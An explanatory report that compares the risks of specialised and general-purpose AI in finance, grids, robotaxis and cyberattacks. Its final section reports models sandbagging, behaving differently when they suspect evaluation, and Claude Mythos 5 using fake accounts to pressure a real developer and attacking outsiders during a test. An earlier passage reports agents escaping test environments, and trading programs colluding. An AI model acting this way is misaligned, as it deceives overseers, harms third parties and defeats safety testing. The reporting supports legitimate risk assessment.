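On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with American markets already under stress, a mutual fund began selling 75,000 stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) worth $4.1 billion. Its selling program was set to make up 9% of trading in the contract, regardless of price or time. According to Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, a sale of that size would usually take about five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

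The program sold quickly because its target was 9% of the market's trading volume. For it to sell 75,000 contracts, the market had to trade about 833,000. That takes five hours at 2,800 contracts a minute, and 20 minutes at 42,000 a minute. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators concluded afterwards that heavy trading doesn't always mean there are plenty of willing buyers. When high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises although hardly anyone wants to keep them. A program that follows volume can then sell fastest when the market is least able to absorb its orders.

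At its lowest the Dow Jones share index was down nearly 990 points, or 9.1% on the day, and about 8,000 stocks fell by 5 to 15%. An automatic rule at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. The Dow closed 348 points down.

The official report on the flash crash blamed the combination of a large automated sale and a stressed market. *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, a 2010 blog post, criticises the report for offering impressive graphs but few real explanations. If the selling program kept to its target, other traders accounted for about 91% of the volume, so much of the crash must have come from their reactions.

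On 1 August 2012, in an ordinary market, the American broker Knight Capital received 212 small orders from retail customers, and its order-routing system responded by sending out millions of its own. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order against the firm, this resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million.

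Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still ran an old function that kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the SEC found that nobody acted on them that day.

Both the fund's program and Knight's router followed fixed rules, so by a strict definition neither case is an AI incident. Some of the firms that reacted to the fund in 2010 may have used models fitted to data, but the official explanation doesn't depend on that. Both cases are still relevant because a fast program can do this kind of damage whether its rules were written by people or learned from data. A learned system could also be harder to repair. Knight's engineers could look for a faulty function, but a trained model may misbehave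 without containing one.

### How separate firms fail together

Borrowing turns a small fall in prices into a large amount of selling. Suppose a fund puts in $10 million of its own money, borrows $90 million and buys $100 million of bonds. If the bonds fall by 5%, the fund loses $5 million, half its own money. To get back to holding ten times its capital, it has to sell $45 million of its remaining $95 million of bonds.

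Suppose 20 such funds license the same model, or train their own models on the same data. A misleading figure gets into the data, and all 20 funds' models recommend selling the same bonds. The price drops further than any single fund expected, partly because firms that would normally buy are using these models too. The drop forces the funds to sell more, as in the example, and the models treat the lower price as a further negative signal. This common-mode failure can happen even if every model works as its designers intended.

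The number of traders matters as well as how alike they are. If N agents each typically buy or sell s shares, and the correlation between any two of their orders is ρ, the typical imbalance between buying and selling is

s × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)).

With 100 agents trading 1,000 shares each, the typical imbalance is 10,000 shares if they act independently and about 33,000 if the correlation between their trades (ρ) is 0.1. With 10,000 agents, the figures rise to 100,000 and about 3.2 million. A slight tendency to act alike may therefore be harmless when few firms use a model but dangerous when most do.

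Firms that follow similar trading strategies can create risk without AI. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes a small number of hedge funds that pursue similar strategies in government bonds with borrowed money. After the war with Iran began, hedge funds cut this kind of borrowing against British bonds by £19 billion, or 21%. Markets coped, but the committee still saw a risk of disorderly selling. AI could add to the problem by leading more firms to choose similar strategies, or reduce it if firms used it to find different ones.

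### Harm to people who apply for credit

A credit model can harm people without moving any market price. Suppose lenders using one tool receive 20 million applications a year, and the tool wrongly refuses 0.5% of them. If each of those 100,000 applicants pays $2,000 more for a loan elsewhere, the cost is $200 million a year. The total would exceed Knight's loss in less than two and a half years, but no exchange would halt trading, and many of the applicants would never learn of the mistake. An insurer's model can do similar harm by overcharging people or refusing to cover them.

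Shared models are a problem in lending too. If five lenders each wrongly refuse one applicant in ten, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same person is 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10.

EU law classes credit scoring as high-risk because it can harm individuals, not because of its possible effects on markets. But lenders that share a model may all underestimate the risk of the same loans and lose money on them at the same time, which can become a market-wide problem.

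In March the Bank of England's committee found little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI, including generative models and agents, for core lending or insurance decisions. Most of the present harm from automated credit decisions therefore probably comes from simpler, specialised models.

### What general-purpose models add

The best recent data on adoption come from a survey of British firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that generative AI accounted for 56% of the AI systems in the survey. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships, though this figure does not measure how much depends on each relationship.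 A specialised trading model may run on the same cloud as a chatbot, so an outage could stop both.

Firms often know little about the AI systems they buy. Only 24% reported a deep understanding of them, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of reporting by the Financial Times.

General-purpose models can also help fraudsters write persuasive messages to thousands of people and keep up a conversation with each. At $2,000 a victim, $100 billion of fraud would take 50 million victims, which is more plausible as a total over several years than as a single event. Firms in the British survey were more worried about hacking. DIGIT reports that 57% rated the present risk of large-scale AI-related cyberattacks as high or severe, and 80% said the same of the next one to three years.

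Agents that trade or move money are still rare. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had agents that supported human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval only for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, at most 9% expected agents to carry out trades, payments or similarly sensitive tasks. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. This presumably refers to newer kinds of AI, since conventional algorithms have traded unaided for years.

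Customers' agents could matter as much as the banks' agents. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that autonomous systems could make deposits move faster. If 5 million of a bank's customers had agents that looked for the safest account, and a rumour led each agent to move £2,000, the bank could lose £10 billion of deposits before its managers had met. Some institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

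### Experiments with AI traders

Researchers have mostly tested language models as traders in simulated markets. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the results on herding seem to conflict. In experiments at the US Federal Reserve, language models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, Fin-Bias, models copied analysts' ratings from the text they were given.

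Both findings could be true of the same model. Herding means following other traders, but agents that ignore each other can still act alike because they have read the same thing, such as a report from an analyst they all trust. The Federal Reserve's result is therefore reassuring about panics that spread from trader to trader, and much less so about common-mode failure.

Several simulations point to the second danger. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes TwinMarket, a simulation of up to 1,000 investor agents in which optimism spread until it produced bubbles. In another simulation, agents with similar instructions traded in similar ways. In a third, StockAgent, the results varied with the language model the traders used, so a market dominated by one supplier's model might reflect that model's tendencies.

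*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) feeds the decisions of real language models into a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for correlated decisions to cause a crash. It also cites earlier work in which traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together, and more capable models acted more alike. If that pattern holds, progress in AI will make traders more likely to fail together when the information they share is wrong. Market rules require the controls that the paper tests, but none of the academic trading designs it rates includes them, though a bank's product might well do so.

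*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds large differences between families of language models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices. Regulators might therefore reduce the danger of models behaving alike simply by discouraging firms from all using the same model.

Trading programs may also learn to collude without being told to. In a simulation at the Wharton School, AI programs that traded with one another arrived at manipulated prices without communicating, by repeatedly responding to each other's moves. In an invented example, two programs each earn $8 a round if both hold back and $5 if both trade aggressively. If one trades aggressively while the other holds back, it earns $10 that round, but the other trades aggressively from then on. Over ten rounds, trading aggressively from the start earns $10 + 9 × $5 = $55, while holding back earns $80. A program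 can learn to hold back by trial and error, without any concept of an agreement.

Such programs can collude without language, so collusion is as much a risk of specialised systems as of general-purpose ones. It is also hard to identify. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* notes that researchers often treat prices above the competitive level as evidence of collusion, but a program may also keep prices high because it hasn't learned to compete.

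Nobody has shown that any of this happens in live markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, and none that recorded coordination between firms. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another review, found no studies of how large numbers of agents affect a market, and treats simulations as a source of hypotheses.

### What the financial authorities have concluded

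The main authorities list risks without clearly ranking them. The Financial Stability Board (2024), which coordinates national regulators, named four: dependence on outside suppliers, correlated markets, cyberattacks and model errors. The Bank of England's committee uses a similar four. The authorities do not divide these risks by type of AI, but the evidence suggests a rough division.

| Channel | Specialised systems | General-purpose models |
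|---|---|---|
| Errors in core decisions | Wrong credit, insurance or trading decisions | Few such uses so far |
| Correlated markets | Algorithms with similar strategies | Agents built on the same model; evidence from simulations only |
| Dependence on suppliers | Shared data and risk software | Few suppliers of models and computing |
| Cyberattack and fraud | Mainly targets | Can help attackers; can also be targets |

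According to a summary of the International Monetary Fund's 2024 work, republished by CNBC Africa, AI could improve risk management and make it easier to buy and sell, but could also make markets more opaque and more vulnerable to cyberattack and manipulation.

The Bank of England has gone furthest towards setting priorities. In March 2026 its committee judged that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, partly because they found it too unpredictable for important work. The committee singled out agents in payments and financial markets for further study. A firm deciding whether to use an agent has little reason to consider how more fraud or sharper price swings would harm others. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned in a June speech that agents that respond alike could "amplify volatility in stress" (reported in The Business Times' *Bank of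 England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). In November the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

Firms in the British survey chose the amplification of cyber risk as the most significant systemic concern. By that measure, general-purpose models would rank as a greater risk than trading algorithms, but this is the opinion of at most 196 firms, and the regulators caution that the survey is not a comprehensive assessment.

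Better data may be slow to arrive. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the Financial Stability Board considered suppliers, market correlations, cyber risks and the governance of models particularly hard to monitor. These are nearly the same four vulnerabilities it had named a year earlier, so regulators have the least information about the risks that worry them most. The Bank of England is trying to gather some of the missing information through Project Logos, which studies AI portfolio managers in simulated markets, and in October it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

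Some of the Bank's warnings about AI concern the industry's finances. The Bank considers the shares of American AI companies expensive and worries about how much those companies borrow. A 10% fall in the value of a $1 trillion company would erase $100 billion even if no AI system made a mistake, so this risk doesn't belong in a ranking of system types.

### Could losses exceed $100 billion?

It would take more than 200 losses the size of Knight's to reach $100 billion, and much of what Knight lost became profit for the people it traded with. The Flash Crash is harder to classify. American shares were worth well over $10 trillion in 2010, so if the whole market fell as far as the Dow, the loss on paper briefly exceeded $900 billion, though prices recovered most of it by the evening. Whether that was a catastrophe depends on whether a price drop that reverses within the hour counts as a loss.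 Most people would say it doesn't, but those who sold at the bottom would disagree.

Trading halts are a good defence against this sort of event, because they give people time to notice that a price makes no sense. American regulators introduced halts for individual shares after the crash, and trading in all shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. Halts help less when the bad news is true or a fund has to repay its lenders anyway.

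Capital rules address the remaining risk by making banks hold enough of their own money to absorb losses. The Bank of England's committee thinks British banks could keep lending through conditions much worse than it expects. But hedge funds don't have to meet the same rules, and banks lend them a lot of money. As a last resort, a central bank can buy assets when too many investors are selling. The Bank of England did this in autumn 2022, when pension funds with similar positions funded by borrowing all had to sell British government bonds.

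These defences make it unlikely that one trading algorithm could cause $100 billion in lasting losses, but many firms making the same mistake over several years could. The 2008 financial crisis cost far more than that, and one of its causes was the industry's widespread use of flawed models of mortgage risk. Those models were specialised, and simple by today's standards. The specialised systems with the greatest potential for damage may therefore be the slow ones that price loans rather than the fast ones that trade.

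General-purpose models could contribute to a loss on that scale by failing as shared infrastructure, or by helping someone attack it. Central banks are less well prepared for this, because they can lend to a bank short of cash but can't restore its customer records or restart its cloud supplier. Britain has a legal regime for supervising such suppliers directly, but in April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that its powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A minister said the government expected to choose the first companies to supervise by the end of the year.

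## How do infrastructure systems compare with general-purpose models?

A modern economy depends on electricity, water and transport networks at least as much as on cloud computing, and AI could help to disrupt these networks in two ways. First, an AI system that controls a network or advises its operators can fail. Most such systems are specialised. Second, someone can use a general-purpose model to attack a network, even one that contains no AI.

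### Where operators use AI

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, such as opening a valve or changing a railway signal. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, issued joint advice on using AI in operational technology. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), sorts these uses by level, following the Purdue model, a standard description of industrial sites.

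| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | None directly; the devices supply data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control of one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows |

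Operators typically use predictive models up to Level 3 and language models only in the business networks, so specialised AI is mostly in the plant and general-purpose AI mostly in the office. The advisory power-grid model from earlier sections belongs in Level 3. A water company might use a similar model to schedule its pumps.

Even a model that only predicts when equipment will need maintenance can cause harm. CISA gives a fictional example in which a company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, and the only risk CISA lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. A failure the model didn't predict could be worse, especially if staff had stopped making their own inspections.

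False alarms matter too, because they distract operators. Suppose five of a company's 1,000 generators will fail in the next month. A model that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 2% of the others will produce about 24 alarms, 20 of them false. Staff may soon start ignoring all the alarms.

### What protects the equipment when the AI is wrong

A bad recommendation has to get past several safeguards before it damages anything. An operator may reject it, and ordinary control software may block the command. There is usually also automatic protection that works without AI. On a power grid, a relay disconnects a line that is carrying a dangerous current, whatever the planning software recommended. On a railway, interlocking stops signallers from sending two trains onto the same stretch of track. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes such arrangements as layers around the equipment, each with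 its own role as an accident develops.

CISA wants operators to keep these layers and add to them. Any process that uses AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and operators should limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person involved. The agencies prefer systems that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because such models can invent plausible but false information. They do not say the same about small predictive models, but they warn that AI in general may be too unreliable to make critical decisions by itself.

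Manual control is a less reliable fallback if staff have stopped practising it, so a plant could become more dangerous over several years without any change to its software.

### How failures spread

Automatic protection is mainly meant to prevent accidents and damage to equipment, and it can do so by cutting off the supply. Suppose five parallel power lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, share a load of 400 megawatts, or 80 each. If one fails, the other four carry 100 each, which is exactly their limit. An AI system then finds that it is cheaper to send 450 megawatts through the same lines. This works for months, with each line carrying 90 megawatts. Then one line fails, the load on each of the others rises to 112.5 megawatts, and their relays disconnect them all as designed, leaving the region without power.

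The AI system in this example used up the spare capacity that had kept an ordinary fault from spreading, without ever making an obvious mistake. Relatedly, CISA lists tighter coupling between actions as a reason AI may increase the risk of cascading failure.

A blackout can disrupt other networks. Water companies need electricity to pump water, and mobile phone masts have limited backup battery power. Repair crews need phones to coordinate, so losing phone service can prolong the blackout. EU law treats AI safety components in these networks as high-risk partly for this reason.

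Infrastructure can fail on a large scale without AI. In August 2003 a blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, partly because an alarm program at an Ohio utility had stopped working without the operators noticing. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion, well below the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe, though a longer blackout could exceed it.

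### Safety integrity levels

Engineers already grade protective systems using IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems. They assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to a safety function, such as shutting down a pump when the pressure gets too high. SIL 4 is the strictest level. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* explains that a function that acts only when something goes wrong is measured by the probability that it fails when needed, while one that works continuously is measured by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

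| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failure when needed | Needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For a function that acts only when needed, the calculation is

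accident frequency = how often the function is needed × chance that it fails.

Suppose the pressure in a plant gets dangerously high once every ten years, and the automatic shutdown fails one time in 2,000, which is within SIL 3. The plant can expect an explosion once in 20,000 years. If a new AI controller lets the pressure get too high once a year, the expected interval falls to 2,000 years, even though the shutdown is as reliable as before. To restore the original interval, the company would need a shutdown that failed only one time in 20,000, which is within SIL 4. So the standard can help a company deal with an unreliable controller without grading the controller itself.

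Engineers can rarely prove such failure rates by testing alone. A system must run for about 3 ÷ r hours without a dangerous failure before they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below r per hour. For the upper limit of SIL 4, 10⁻⁸, that is 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years for a single unit. Engineers therefore calculate failure rates from component data, build in spare components, and follow a strict development process, all of which the standard requires.

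### Why the method doesn't suit a general-purpose model

The method works best for a controller with a limited set of inputs and actions. A pump controller might read four sensors, each with a known range, and control only the pump's speed. Engineers can work out what happens when a sensor fails or the speed reaches its maximum, and list the possible accidents.

A general-purpose model accepts almost any text, and often images and files as well. If testers ask one a million questions and get a single dangerous answer, they can't conclude that one answer in a million will be dangerous in use, because customers will ask different questions. An attacker who finds wording that produces the dangerous answer may also be able to use it repeatedly, whereas how often a worn valve fails doesn't depend on whether anyone wants it to.

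The list of possible accidents is also missing. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, compare frontier AI with new medicines. Regulators may not know how often a drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how serious it can be. With frontier AI, analysts can't even name all the events that need a probability. The paper starts from a simple insurance model, in which

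total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

N is the number of harmful events in a period, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Engineers can use experience to estimate both for a pump, but nobody can give the range of Z for a frontier model without first knowing what could go wrong.

This is a strong argument against giving a chatbot a SIL, but it doesn't apply equally to every use of a general-purpose model. An engineer could let a language model choose among three approved pump speeds and nothing else. The model's inputs would still be open-ended, but the worst it could do to the pump is choose the wrong speed at the wrong time, which engineers could analyse.

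Specialised systems aren't always a good fit either. A neural network trained on last year's sensor readings can become less accurate after a company changes its process, and engineers may find it hard to work out why the network made a particular decision. CISA warns about both problems and adds that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. The most important factor in this kind of analysis is whether engineers can put firm limits on what a system does.

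### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best exposure data of any specialised system discussed here, because operators record every mile. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports figures from more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in similar conditions, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths.

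Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but an independent study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes the study, which was done by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that insurers fund. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82%, which counts only crashes with injuries, but it would be hard to dismiss both results.

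In November 2026 California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Several had entered a section closed for construction, and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

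On 19 November Waymo filed two safety recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, some of which had entered closed lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was still working on a remedy (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

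Software fixes have not always been enough. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a recall notice that lists at least eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but within days three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. American regulators are also asking whether a 2025 update stopped the cars from passing stationary school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said that the whole fleet had the update (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The problem therefore continued, though the update may still have helped, because the period after it was probably longer and the fleet may have grown.

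### A good average and a shared fault

The crash figures and the recalls are compatible, because an average crash rate is weak evidence of whether many crashes could happen at once. Suppose that in one year a fleet of human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, spread evenly, and a driverless fleet has 18. Then a faulty map update sends 200 driverless cars into the wrong lane on the same morning, and 50 of them have injury crashes. The driverless total for the year is 68, still 32% lower than the human total. But 50 of those crashes happened in one morning, and the record up to the day before showed an 82% improvement over human drivers, with no warning of the failure.

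This is the same common-mode failure that can make separate trading firms sell together. Human drivers make more mistakes, but a mistake by one driver in Phoenix doesn't mean thousands of others will make it too. But Waymo could stop all its freeway rides at once after discovering the fault, which nobody can do with tired or drunk drivers.

The average also covers conditions that may have changed. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so past miles may have been driven by a different system from the one now on the road. Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California only in November 2025, so a good overall record may not indicate much about freeway safety. Reimer also pointed out that remote staff can help the cars when they get into trouble. The crash rate therefore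 measures the cars and those staff together.

The size of the fleet limits the worst outcome. Even if each of the 4,488 cars killed ten people, the total would be 44,880, far below a million. That limit would not apply to a fleet of 20 million cars with the same software, so a ranking by worst outcome would have to change as fleets grew.

### Attacks with the help of general-purpose models

The risk from AI-aided attacks is harder to measure, but the evidence changed quickly in late 2026. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining software originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models, or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. The most prominent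 of these testing tools was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission.

The NCSC found that these tools worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. It also found that they exploited no new weaknesses and gave a typical attacker no new capability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

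On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI did not name the American agencies targeted or say who was responsible. An earlier FBI alert about Artex listed energy, healthcare and telecommunications among the industries under attack.

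The word "infrastructure" can make these warnings sound worse than they are. The FBI counts government and law enforcement as infrastructure sectors, and an attack on an energy company may get no further than its email. To cut off the power, an intruder usually has to get from the business network into the control network, understand the equipment there, and get past the automatic protection. As reported, neither the British nor the American warning describes an attack that did this. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, which suggests the agency expects something more serious than it has yet seen.

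Faster and cheaper attacks can still greatly increase the risk. If attackers make 100 attempts a year on a country's utilities and 2% succeed, there are two breaches. If AI makes attempts cheap enough that attackers make 1,000, there are 20 breaches, even though the attackers are no more skilled. Better basic security that cut the success rate to 0.2% would bring breaches back down to two. For now, general-purpose models seem to affect the likelihood of a successful attack more than its severity, much as language models mainly affect who can attempt a biological attack.

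That could change. The NCSC's 1 December warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only speeds up familiar attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during tests in summer 2026, AI agents from several leading companies reached real systems outside the test environment, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

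The case for layers of protection is also weaker against a deliberate attack. If three layers each fail independently one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million. An intruder with access to all three can disable them one after another, so the failures are no longer independent. Attackers tried something similar without AI in 2017, when they put malicious software, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely, which led engineers to discover the attack.

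A specialised controller's safety rating covers accidental equipment failures, so a good rating can't be used to set an upper limit on what an attacker could do with a general-purpose model.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures affected Microsoft, banks and American government agencies, including the National Security Agency. A network fault also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI or a coordinated attack. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Skinner writes that officials attributed most of them to technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

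The outages therefore shouldn't count as AI-aided attacks in a ranking, but they give an idea of what the failure of a shared supplier can cost. A headline on the page of Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) put insurance losses from the Microsoft outage at $100 million to $700 million. Insurance covers only part of the damage, but even the higher figure is less than 1% of $100 billion.

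AI may have contributed indirectly to at least one failure, the National Security Agency's outage. Organisations are hurrying to repair security flaws that AI has found, and a hasty repair can break a system. The US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to such repairs. If that is right, a general-purpose model can contribute to an infrastructure failure even when its users are trying to prevent one, and neither a safety rating for the equipment nor a count of cyberattacks would record its contribution.

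## How are unknown capabilities and hidden deployments handled?

People who rank AI systems by risk may not know what a system can do or where others are using it. In the formula N × p × L for the expected loss from a class of systems, unknown capabilities make the probability (p) and size (L) of a loss uncertain, and hidden deployments make the number of systems (N) uncertain.

Unknown capabilities and hidden deployments also need different remedies. Better testing can reveal what a new language model can do, which even its developer may not fully know. But an army already knows where it has installed its targeting software, and outsiders will usually find out only if the army discloses it or somebody leaks it.

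### What tests can miss

A model that passes a test has the ability being tested, but one that fails may have it too. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack, the testers may have worded the task badly or left out a tool that a criminal would supply. A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why AI companies can't simply learn from accidents as older industries did.

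Specialised systems can also surprise their users. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, recall that American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. This happened even though the Patriot had a narrow job and had been tested for decades, but engineers could at least re-examine a product that had not changed. Generative models do many tasks and change every few months, so Kane and Chaudhry consider a single round of pre-deployment testing obsolete.

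### Models that recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests some models before release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

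A model can notice a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results are worthless. Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect in its own audits, where it examined the model's internal states. It found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

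An analyst can express the problem as a wider range for the model's rate of bad behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. By the rule that safety engineers use for failure rates, the analyst can be 95% confident that its true rate of bad behaviour in such situations is below 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. If the analyst discards 960 runs because the model suspected a test, only 40 remain, and the limit rises to 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. Discarding every such run is the most pessimistic treatment, but it shows how much the limit can depend on whether suspicion changes behaviour.

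Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations, the older Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving its code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe the situation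 isn't real.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being tested. An analyst who rates the newer models as less risky because of these results is assuming that training explains the improvement.

### Unreleased models and a fast trend

Outsiders can rarely test the strongest models. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Keeping a model internal greatly reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but the company's staff still use it and somebody could steal it. California's SB 53 partly accounts for these remaining risks. Stelling and colleagues note that it requires large developers to cover internal use in their published safety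 frameworks.

Even outsiders with unusual access can't always share what they learn. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping its competitors, but readers can't check the conclusions without that evidence.

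Capabilities are also changing quickly. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The tasks are largely in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over a year, that implies growth by a factor of

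2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10.

In January, METR (2026) cited an earlier estimate that the length of tasks models can handle doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. At the newer rate, if a ranking took six months to compile, new models would by then handle tasks about three times as long as the ranked models could.

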